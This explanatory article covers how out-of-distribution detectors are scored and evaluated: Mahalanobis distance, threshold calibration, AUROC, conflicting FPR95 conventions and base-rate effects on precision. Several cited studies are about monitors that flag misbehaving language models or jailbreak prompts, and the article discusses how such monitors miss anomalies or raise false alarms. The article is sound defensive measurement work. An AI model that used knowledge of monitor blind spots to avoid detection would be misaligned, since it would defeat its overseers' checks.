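# Evaluation metrics for out-of-distribution detectors and their meaning when anomalies are rare

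## Scores, thresholds and the errors a detector can make

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data used to build a machine-learning model. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal will assign one of its ten labels to a photograph of a lorry, often confidently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, point out that deep networks tend to give high-confidence predictions on such inputs, so a model's own confidence is a poor way to detect them. An OOD detector is a separate check that gives each input a score for how unlike normal data it is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

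In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two typical uses of OOD detection: detecting a disease absent from a diagnostic system's training data, and detecting an unknown scene in which driving software should hand control to a human. They distinguish this task from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on ordinary inputs. An OOD detector is correct to flag an unusual input even if the model gives the right answer. Lu and colleagues also treat anomaly detection as a neighbouring field with its own practices, but "anomaly" and "OOD input" are synonyms in what follows.

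### What an alarm sets off

An alarm matters because of the action that follows it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention human intervention and a more conservative fallback policy as possible responses. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a monitor whose alarm makes the system abstain and send the user a safe fallback message before the model produces any words. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes either blocking the response or sending the conversation to the developer for review.

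A false alarm can mean a refused customer or a wasted hour of a reviewer's time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adds that operators bear these consequences per task, while evaluators usually count errors per row of a dataset. The difference can be large for software agents, which take many steps to finish one job. If a harmless task gives the detector ten independent chances to raise an alarm, each with a 5 percent risk of a false one, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Evaluators therefore have to define what counts as one input before they count errors.

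The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an anomaly, because being unusual and being harmful are different properties. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, and a monitor that combined a safety classifier with an OOD detector flagged 98.4 percent of them. The researchers count these as false positives because their monitor is supposed to catch unsafe conversations. As OOD detections, however, the flags were correct, because the conversations lay outside the detector's data. Adding 20 Swahili examples to that data reduced the share flagged to 7.6 percent.

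### A detector that measures distance between activations

One detector serves as the running example from here on. A neural network turns an input into lists of numbers, its activations, one list per layer. Inputs of the same kind tend to produce similar lists, so the detector can take the activations at one layer and measure how far they lie from those of normal inputs. Plain straight-line distance does this badly, since some activations vary widely across normal inputs and others hardly move. Mahalanobis distance corrects for that by scaling each deviation by the spread of the normal data:

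s(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ]

Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, and μ is the average of f(x) over a set of normal inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over those same inputs. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual activations, and its other entries measure how each pair of activations varies together.

Suppose a network has only two activations. Over normal inputs, the first has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9, the second has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. An input with activations (19, 8) deviates from the mean by 9 and 4, so its score is √(9²/9 + 4²/1) = √(9 + 16) = 5. A second input, at (14, 13), deviates by 4 and 9, so its score is √(4²/9 + 9²/1) = √82.8, about 9.1. Both inputs are at a straight-line distance of 9.8 from the mean, but the second is much more anomalous because its larger deviation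 is in the activation that varies less over normal inputs. The score also accounts for correlations. If two activations nearly always rise together, an input that raises one and lowers the other gets a high score even when neither value is unusual by itself.

Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced a score of this kind for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They computed one mean per image class, with a shared covariance matrix, and took the distance to the nearest class. The running example is the simpler version with a single mean, which Feng and colleagues applied to the final-layer activations of a language model on safe conversations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the same formula as one of its baselines, then maps the distance to a number between 0 and 1. One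 of its mappings is a smooth S-shaped curve, which preserves the order of the distances, so an equivalent threshold on the new scale gives the same alarms.

The score has no natural scale. In the two-activation network a distance of 9 is extreme, but Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100. The number of activations explains most of this difference. If μ and Σ are accurate, the squared distance of a normal input averages exactly the number of activations. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model, has 4,096 activations per layer, so an ordinary input has a distance of about 64. To tell whether an input with a score of 70 is strange, we have to compare that score with the scores of normal inputs, and the threshold has to come from the same comparison.

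### Four outcomes and four rates

The detector raises an alarm when the score s(x) exceeds the threshold τ. In the two-activation network, only the second input sets off an alarm at τ = 6, but both do at τ = 4.5. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs.

Anomalies are the positive class throughout, so a "positive" is an input that ought to raise an alarm. Suppose an evaluator runs the detector at one fixed threshold on 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are anomalies:

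| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table.

- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate, is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm: 80/100, or 80 percent.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm: 45/900, or 5 percent.
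- Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies: 80/125, or 64 percent.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all inputs that are anomalies: 100/1,000, or 10 percent.

The TPR and FPR at one threshold make up an operating point. Moving the threshold gives a different pair, and AUROC, the most common summary metric, combines the pairs from all thresholds into one number.

In this table, 45 of the 125 alarms are false, or 36 percent. The FPR is easy to misread as this share, which is about seven times as large. Both fractions have the number of false alarms as the numerator, but the denominator is all in-distribution inputs for the FPR and all alarms for this share.

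Precision depends on the mix of inputs because its denominator, the total of the "Alarm" column, includes counts from both rows of the table. The TPR uses only the top row and the FPR only the second, so neither depends on the mix. With the same detector and threshold but different proportions among the 1,000 inputs, the expected counts are as follows.

| Anomalies | Normal inputs | True alarms | False alarms | TPR | FPR | Precision |
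|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 25 | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 100 | 900 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 980 | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% | 25% |

Precision falls from 94 to 25 percent although the detector has not changed (Bayes' rule gives the general relation). A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate, and experimenters usually choose the base rate in published tests. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, used one anomaly for every five normal inputs in all their experiments, a base rate of about 17 percent.

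Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. In the last row the detector is right on 947 of 1,000 inputs, while one that never raised an alarm would be right on 980.

Treating TPR and FPR as stable assumes that only the proportions of the two classes change, not the inputs within each class. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, explain when this is reasonable. In an epidemic, more people are infected but the infection still causes the same symptoms, so a test's two rates should stay the same. They give mobile-phone fraud as a case where the assumption may fail. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and if one group grows faster than the others, the "normal" class changes.

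The table above can illustrate this effect. Suppose the 900 normal inputs consist of 800 in English, of which 20 raise an alarm, and 100 in other languages, of which 25 do. That gives the 45 false alarms and the 5 percent FPR. If the mix changes to 600 English inputs and 300 in other languages, with the same rates within each group, English inputs give 15 false alarms and the others 75. The FPR doubles to 10 percent, although the detector, threshold and base rate are the same.

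### Papers that call normal inputs positive

Hendrycks and colleagues treat anomalies as the positive class, while Lee and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive and give higher scores to more normal inputs. Both conventions are common, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will confuse false positives with false negatives.

Results can be converted directly from one convention to the other. Lee and colleagues' true-negative rate is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, which is the TPR as defined above. Their true-positive rate is the share of normal inputs it lets through, which is one minus the FPR. In one test, on a network trained on a standard set of small photographs, they report that the true-negative rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate rose from 45.6 percent with an earlier detector to 90.9 percent with theirs. With anomalies as positives, these figures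 are TPRs at an FPR of 5 percent. The commonly reported FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate, also describes different operating points under the two conventions.

### Three sets of normal data

Normal data enter an evaluation of this detector in three places. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear formal version of this in a study of detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a language model's safety training.

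The reference set, R, shapes the score. For the running example it supplies μ and Σ. (Some detectors also use examples of attacks as reference data; this one needs only normal inputs.) The calibration set, C, fixes the threshold. The evaluator picks a target FPR, α, scores every input in C, and sets τ at the point that a share α of those scores exceed:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x; R) : x in C }

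With α = 5 percent and 200 calibration inputs, 10 of them score above τ. The realized FPR is the share of the test set, B, that raises an alarm. If 31 of 500 fresh normal inputs raise one, the realized FPR is 6.2 percent, against a target of 5 percent. Changing the calibration set, C, moves only the threshold, but changing the reference data, R, changes every score, so the evaluator must then set the threshold again.

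Reusing R as C saves data but biases the threshold downwards. The reference inputs were used to estimate μ and Σ, so they lie closer to the centre than new inputs of the same kind. For Gaussian data with n reference inputs and k activations, the squared distance averages k(n − 1)/n for the reference inputs and k(n² − 1)/[n(n − k − 2)] for new ones. At n = 200 and k = 32, these averages are 31.8 and 38.6. A threshold set on the reference inputs will therefore raise too many alarms on new inputs, and the gap between the averages widens as k approaches n.

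*SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of software that recognises coughs in audio recordings, introduced a severe bias by using the same validation set for its reference centre and its threshold. The centre came from genuine coughs in that set, which had an average distance of 30.8, and the threshold was 39.5. In the test set, the average distance of genuine coughs was 44.7, so the typical genuine cough exceeded the threshold. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall (with coughs as the positive class), dropped from 82.0 to 34.3 percent. The paper concludes that the area under the curve, 0.86, is a fair summary of performance and that no single tuned threshold is. That conclusion seems premature, because a deployed system needs a threshold, and choosing one on a separate set of coughs would have avoided the bias.

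When normal data are scarce, leave-one-out scoring can partly replace a separate calibration set. Min and colleagues used the same 200 clean examples for fitting and calibration. To remove what they call the "downward bias of self-scored distances", they scored each example with a covariance matrix refitted on the other 199. They aimed for an FPR of 10 percent but measured averages between 12.5 and 15.7 percent on four language models. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that they refitted only the last stage of the score, while the means and spreads from the earlier stages still came from all 200 examples.

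The calibration set cannot also serve as the test set. Feng and colleagues chose their threshold so that 1 percent of the safe conversations in their test data would exceed it. This gives every method the same FPR, so a benchmark can compare their detection rates. But because the threshold was chosen to produce that 1 percent, about 22 of the 2,160 safe conversations had to raise an alarm whatever the detector was like. Measuring how often the detector raises false alarms requires safe conversations that were not used to set the threshold. These also have to differ in substance from the ones that were, which is why Tehabsim and colleagues removed duplicates and overlaps between their calibration and evaluation prompts.

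## Computing AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection

Papers usually compare detectors before a threshold has been chosen. AUROC summarizes performance across every operating point, whereas FPR95 measures the false-positive rate at only one, and which one varies between papers.

### The ROC curve

Suppose a detector gives five normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four anomalies the scores 5, 7, 8 and 9. No score exceeds a threshold of 9, so the TPR and the FPR are both zero at that threshold. Lowering the threshold flags the inputs one at a time, highest score first. Each flagged anomaly adds a quarter to the TPR, and each flagged normal input adds a fifth to the FPR.

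| Threshold | Input that starts to raise an alarm | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | anomaly with score 9 | 25% | 0% |
| 7 | anomaly with score 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | anomaly with score 7 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | normal input with score 6 | 75% | 20% |
| 4 | anomaly with score 5 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | normal input with score 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | normal input with score 3 | 100% | 60% |
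| 1 | normal input with score 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | normal input with score 1 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the TPR (vertical) against the FPR (horizontal) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In this example, the curve rises vertically to a TPR of 75 percent, runs right to an FPR of 20 percent, rises again to a TPR of 100 percent and then follows the top edge to the corner. A perfect detector's curve would go up the left edge to the top and then along the top edge. A detector that raised alarms at random would flag the same share of both classes at every threshold, so its curve would be the diagonal.

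AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve has a height of 0.75 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, which contributes 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to the area. It has a height of 1 over the remaining four fifths, which contribute 0.8. The AUROC is therefore 0.95, compared with 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that raises alarms at random.

### AUROC as a ranking probability

Comparing each anomaly with each normal input gives the same number. Four anomalies and five normal inputs make 20 pairs, and the anomaly scores higher in 19 of them. The exception is the anomaly with score 5 and the normal input with score 6. So AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as half.

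Each step to the right corresponds to one normal input and is one fifth wide. The height of the curve at that step is the share of anomalies that already raise an alarm, which are the ones that score higher than that input. Adding up the strips therefore averages this share over all the normal inputs, so the area equals the probability.

With thousands of inputs, going through every pair is slow, but ranks give the same answer. Sort all inputs by score, number them from the lowest up, and let R be the sum of the anomalies' ranks. For m anomalies and n normal inputs,

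AUROC = [R − m(m + 1)/2] / (mn)

In the example, each score from 1 to 9 equals its rank, so R = 5 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 29 and AUROC = (29 − 10)/20 = 0.95.

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of anomalies in the test set. If the test set held a hundred copies of each normal input, 1,900 of 2,000 pairs would be in order and the AUROC would still be 0.95. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, would fall.) AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing detectors across test sets with different proportions of anomalies, but it is not enough on its own to determine how many alarms will be real.

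AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect. Swapping which class counts as positive has no effect either, provided the scores are reversed too. Reversing only the labels or only the scores turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05. A value well below 0.5 can therefore indicate a coding mistake, though a detector can also get the order wrong without one. *GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several stripped-down versions of a detector for graph data. On a network of Twitch users, one version had an AUROC of 0.10, so about nine in ten of the pairs were in the wrong order.

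*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detectors for image classifiers, describes AUROC as the probability that the detector correctly separates normal and OOD samples. This probability concerns pairs of one anomaly and one normal input, whereas a deployed detector receives one input at a time and compares its score with a fixed threshold. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore does not mean that the detector is right about 95 percent of inputs.

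### Two meanings of FPR95

Hendrycks and colleagues count anomalies as positive and define FPR95 as the probability that a normal input raises a false alarm when the detector catches 95 percent of anomalies. FPR95 is computed as the fraction of normal inputs that score above the highest threshold that still catches at least 95 percent of anomalies. The example has only four anomalies, so the detector must catch all four. This requires a threshold just below 5, where one normal input in five raises an alarm, so FPR95 is 20 percent.

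Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) use the same term for a different quantity in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, a widely used detector for image classifiers. Like Lee and colleagues, they count normal inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies missed when 5 percent of normal inputs raise an alarm. In the example, letting 95 percent of the five normal inputs pass means letting all five pass. The threshold has to be 6, so the detector misses the anomaly with score 5, and this version of FPR95 is 25 percent.

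| | Anomalies positive | Normal inputs positive |
|---|---|---|
| The 95 percent refers to | anomalies caught | normal inputs that pass |
| FPR95 measures | normal inputs flagged | anomalies missed |
| The threshold comes from | anomalies | normal inputs |
| FPR95 in the nine-score example | 20% | 25% |

Lower is better in both columns, and a useless detector gets the same value in both. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning systems, points out that an uninformative detector has an FPR95 of about 95 percent, because random alarms flag equal shares of the two classes. An FPR95 of 60 percent is poor but much better than chance.

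The second column is closer to how an operator works, because the operator usually has normal data when setting the threshold but often has no anomalies. Its weakness is its name, a problem that *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids by counting anomalies as positive and reporting the TPR at an FPR of 5 percent. This value equals one minus the Liang version of FPR95.

*ICONIC-444* (2026), an image dataset for industrial sorting, uses the second meaning, with normal inputs as positives. Flagging normal inputs wastes good material, while missing anomalies lets contaminants through. A detector called GRAM had an FPR95 of 90.6 percent on wood pellets, which means it caught 9.4 percent of the pellets while flagging 5 percent of the good material. Random alarms at that rate would have caught 5 percent of the pellets. The paper also recommends a stricter FPR99, the share of anomalies missed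 when 1 percent of normal inputs raise an alarm.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that never state one. To show that the choice matters, they simulated the scores of nine imaginary detectors. Three of these had the same AUROC of 0.847:

| Simulated detector | Normal inputs flagged when 95% of anomalies are caught | Anomalies missed when 5% of normal inputs are flagged |
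|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | 60.8% | 46.5% |
| Model 8 | 46.3% | 80.1% |
| Model 9 | 62.6% | 53.7% |

Model 8 is the best of the three by the first measure and by far the worst by the second, and a paper could honestly report either number as its FPR95.

The convention may differ even between versions of one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues state that OpenOOD v1.5 treats anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list the original 2022 OpenOOD among the works that treat normal inputs as positive. If so, FPR95 figures from the two versions are not directly comparable. The two papers also disagree about a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a precedent for treating anomalies as positive, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list it among the works that treat normal inputs as positive.

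Later papers still define FPR95 inconsistently. *GOLD*, by Wang and colleagues, first defines it as the false-positive rate of OOD examples when the true-positive rate of normal examples is 95 percent, but a few sentences later in the same paragraph explains it as the probability of mistaking normal samples for OOD ones. Lu and colleagues define it as the share of OOD samples taken for normal and then say that it reflects a tendency towards "false alarms", although an anomaly taken for normal raises no alarm. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) defines it in terms of positives and negatives without saying which class is which. By contrast, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) states that it follows Liang's convention.

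Software libraries also differ on which class is positive. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, anomalies carry the label 1, which marks the positive class. Another Python library, detectors, treats normal inputs as positive. To check which convention a piece of code uses, an evaluator can run it on the nine scores from the example. If the code takes the first threshold at which the true-positive rate reaches 95 percent, it will return a false-positive rate of 20 percent under one convention and 25 percent under the other.

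### What an AUROC implies about detection rates

An AUROC does not determine the TPR at any particular FPR, but a simple model of the scores gives a rough estimate of it.

Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of anomalies follow the same curve shifted up by d. Take a random anomaly and a random normal input. The difference between their scores is again Gaussian, with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

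AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Now let z(α) be the point that a share α of the curve exceeds: 1.645 for 5 percent, 2.326 for 1 percent and 3.090 for 0.1 percent. A threshold at z(α) gives an FPR of α and

TPR = Φ(d − z(α))

Catching 95 percent of anomalies instead requires a threshold 1.645 below their mean, at d − 1.645. FPR95 is the share of normal inputs above that threshold, Φ(1.645 − d). Under Liang's convention, the threshold is 1.645, and the share of anomalies below it is also Φ(1.645 − d). The two versions of FPR95 are equal here because the bell curves have the same width.

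For an AUROC of 0.95, d/√2 has to be 1.645, so d is 2.326. FPR95 is then Φ(−0.681), or 25 percent. At an FPR of 1 percent the threshold is also 2.326, exactly the mean anomaly score, and the detector catches half of the anomalies. Other values follow in the same way:

| AUROC | d | FPR95 | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 68% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 43% | 30% | 10% |
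| 0.95 | 2.33 | 25% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 10% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 0.3% | 98% | 90% |

Small differences in the AUROC column can correspond to large differences in error rates. Raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts FPR95 to a fifth. Even with an AUROC of 0.99, a detector still misses about four anomalies in ten when false alarms are limited to one normal input in a thousand.

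### When real scores depart from the model

The equal-width assumption does a lot of work in that table. If the anomaly scores have standard deviation s instead of 1, the AUROC becomes Φ(d/√(1 + s²)), and detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently. All three detectors below have an AUROC of 0.95:

| Spread of anomaly scores (s) | Normal inputs flagged at 95% TPR | Anomalies missed at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
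|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 35% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 22% |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 75% | 62% |

When the anomalies' scores are spread widely, a strict threshold still catches the many that score far above any normal input, but it can miss nearly all of them when their scores fall in a narrow band. The two versions of FPR95 also move in opposite directions, as they did for the simulated detectors of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues.

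Published results contain departures of this kind. Liang and colleagues compared ODIN with a baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence in its top answer. The normal inputs were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The anomalies came from Tiny ImageNet (photographs of other objects), LSUN (photographs of scenes) or random noise. Their FPR95 figures are shares of anomalies missed at an FPR of 5 percent, and the equal-width model predicts that share from the AUROC:

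| Detector and network | Normal inputs | Anomalies | AUROC | Missed, by the model | Missed, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.991 | 4% | 4.3% |
| ODIN, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 0.954 | 23% | 17.6% |
| Baseline, DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 0.954 | 23% | 33.6% |
| Baseline, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.843 | 59% | 99.2% |

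The first row fits the model well. The next two have identical AUROCs on the same normal inputs and anomalies, but one detector misses nearly twice as many anomalies as the other. In the last row, the detector has an AUROC of 0.843 but is useless at this threshold, where it catches 0.8 percent of the noise images, fewer than random alarms would at the same FPR. This is probably because nearly all the noise images received similar scores, higher than those of most CIFAR-100 photographs but lower than those of the top 5 percent.

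A few unusual normal inputs can have a similar effect. They stretch the upper tail of the normal scores, so a strict threshold has to be higher to exclude them. For a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, these could be legitimate inputs in a rare language. A mixture of easy and hard anomalies causes a different problem. If 90 percent of anomalies are easy to detect and 10 percent look almost normal, the threshold for catching 95 percent falls among the hard ones. FPR95 with anomalies as positives then mostly measures performance on the hard group, even though a strict threshold would catch all the easy ones.

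The detector with the best AUROC therefore often has the best FPR95 too, but not always. *OOD-RL-Bench* found that the same detector was best on both measures for eight of its nine kinds of anomaly. In a comparison that Lu and colleagues compiled of detectors built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, AdaNeg had a better average AUROC than CSP (0.967 against 0.958) but a worse average FPR95 (18.9 percent against 17.5 percent).

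The Gaussian table works best as a check. If a paper reports an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR95 far from 25 percent, the score distributions have unequal widths or irregular shapes, and the table's other columns will be unreliable too. An FPR95 near 25 percent is weaker evidence that the table applies, because it gives little information about the extreme tail of the scores of normal inputs. The detection rate at an FPR of 0.1 percent therefore has to be measured directly.

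### A separate threshold for each test dataset

Most evaluations use several sets of anomalies and compute the metrics separately for each. With anomalies as positives, the FPR95 threshold changes from set to set, because it is set to detect 95 percent of the anomalies in each one. A deployed detector has to use one threshold for all anomalies, because the operator does not know which kind will arrive next.

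Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 2 percent on house numbers and 40 percent on unfamiliar animals. The average is 21 percent, but no threshold catches 95 percent of each group at that false-positive rate. The lower of the two thresholds catches at least 95 percent of each and flags 40 percent of normal inputs. To guarantee the detection rate on every set, the operator must accept the largest FPR95 in the table. The headline FPR95 figures of Hendrycks and colleagues are also averages over several anomaly datasets. They can still be used to rank detectors, but they are not false-alarm rates that a user could expect.

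Averaging is less of a problem for the other metrics. If the score and the normal inputs stay the same, the mean AUROC over several anomaly sets equals the AUROC on an equal mixture of them, because both are averages over pairs of one normal and one anomalous input. The same is true of Liang's version of FPR95, because its threshold depends only on the normal inputs, and the share of anomalies missed at that threshold is an average over anomalies.

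Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how much the results change when all anomaly sets share one threshold. They ran ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on several anomaly sets, including Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The first row below uses a separate threshold for each set, chosen so that the detector's two error rates are equal. The second uses one threshold that flags 5 percent of normal inputs, and the third uses one threshold chosen with CIFAR-100 as a separate validation set of anomalies.

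| Threshold | Normal inputs flagged | Tiny ImageNet missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each anomaly set | 4.7% and 18.5% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| Shared, from normal inputs | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Shared, from CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |

The first row makes the detector look fairly good on both sets, but in use an operator would have to choose between missing half of the house numbers and flagging a fifth of ordinary photographs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on normal data, or on validation anomalies excluded from the final test, and using the same threshold for every test set.

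Tuning can bring the problem back even when the threshold comes from normal data. ODIN has two settings: a temperature that softens the classifier's confidence, and the size of a small change to the image that raises this confidence. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each anomaly dataset and searched 10 temperatures and 21 sizes for the pair that missed the fewest anomalies. Both the score and the threshold could therefore differ between datasets. However, they report in an appendix that the choice of anomalies for tuning appears to be unimportant.

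Later results give some reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues tuned each detector on validation anomalies whose categories did not overlap with those in the test. On CIFAR-10, ODIN then averaged an AUROC of 0.829 on anomalies that resemble the normal images and 0.880 on more distant ones. The plain confidence baseline, which ODIN had clearly beaten in the original paper, scored higher, at 0.880 and 0.907. The networks and most of the anomaly sets also differed from those in the original paper, so the change in tuning may explain only part of the reversal.

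## Turning error rates into alarms at a given base rate

The precision of a detector's alarms follows from its TPR, its FPR and the base rate. If a share π of N inputs are anomalies, the detector catches πN × TPR of them and also flags (1 − π)N × FPR normal inputs. Dividing real alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives Bayes' rule for alarms:

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

It is often easier to work with the ratio of real to false alarms:

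real alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The factor π / (1 − π) depends only on how common anomalies are, while TPR / FPR depends on the detector and its threshold. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, π / (1 − π) is 1/999, so the TPR has to be 999 times the FPR for half of the alarms to be real.

### A million inputs with 1,000 anomalies

Suppose a system handles a million inputs, 1,000 of them anomalies, and a paper reports an FPR95 of 20 percent for its detector. The number of alarms depends on which class the paper calls positive:

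| | Anomalies positive | Normal inputs positive |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |
| Real alarms | 950 | 800 |
| False alarms | 199,800 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 1.6% |

A reader who guesses the wrong convention gets the number of false alarms wrong by a factor of four. Neither operating point is very useful, because even the better one gives 62 false alarms for every true alarm.

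Stricter thresholds improve precision. In the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83 percent of anomalies at an FPR of 1 percent. That gives 830 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, a precision of about 8 percent. At an FPR of 0.1 percent, it catches 58 percent of anomalies. That gives 580 real alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of about 37 percent.

The formula can also be turned round to find the FPR that a wanted precision P requires:

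FPR = TPR × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − P) / P]

For a TPR of 80 percent, the highest acceptable FPRs are:

| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 8.9% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 7.3% | 0.81% | 0.090% |
| 0.1% | 0.72% | 0.080% | 0.0089% |
| 0.01% | 0.072% | 0.0080% | 0.00089% |

The TPR in this formula is the one at the new, stricter threshold. At an FPR of 0.08 percent, the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has a TPR of only about 55 percent, so its precision is 41 percent rather than 50. Its precision reaches 50 percent at an FPR of 0.05 percent, where the detector misses half of the anomalies.

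### Axelsson's intrusion-detection calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives an early example of this problem from computer security. It describes a hypothetical installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson guessed that there would be one or two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave, that each one affects about ten records. Two intrusions a day would then affect 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

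With a perfect TPR, the precision is

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × FPR)

Even with perfect detection, the FPR has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. If the TPR is a more realistic 70 percent, the precision at that FPR falls only to 58 percent. A tenfold increase in the FPR lowers the precision much more, to 17 percent even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is a detector's ability to suppress false alarms.

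Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. A budget of 100 false alarms a day therefore allows an FPR of 1 in 1,000. A detector that uses the whole budget raises at most two real alarms along with the 100 false ones, so its precision is at most about 2 percent.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that an input without an alarm is harmless. This probability is close to 1 at any TPR because nearly all inputs are harmless. A high value is therefore not evidence that a detector works, and the same is true of plain accuracy.

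The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the required FPR with published test results. Several detectors had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few came close to the target. Axelsson admits that the base rate is subjective, but the conclusion does not depend much on its exact value. Even with ten times as many intrusions, precision at the 100-alarm budget would be only 17 percent.

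### Fixing the unit before counting

The base rate, TPR and FPR all have to refer to the same unit. In Axelsson's example, the base rate is the same for records (20 in a million) as for events (2 in 100,000), because the calculation groups normal records in tens as well. But if there are 24 users and the two intrusions hit two of them, the base rate is 8 percent per user per day.

If an evaluator combines the 8 percent base rate per user with the FPR of 1 in 1,000 per event, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 99 percent, even though 98 percent of the detector's alarms are false. To count by user, the evaluator must also convert the FPR. Each user generates about 4,200 events a day, so if false alarms are independent, the chance that a harmless user sets off at least one in a day is 1 − 0.999⁴²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Nearly every user is flagged every day, and about 8 percent of flagged users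 were really attacked, the same share as among all users.

Published base rates also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01 percent of messages do. Using the user figure as the base rate for a detector that scores single messages would overestimate the ratio of real to false alarms sevenfold. OpenAI also warns that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

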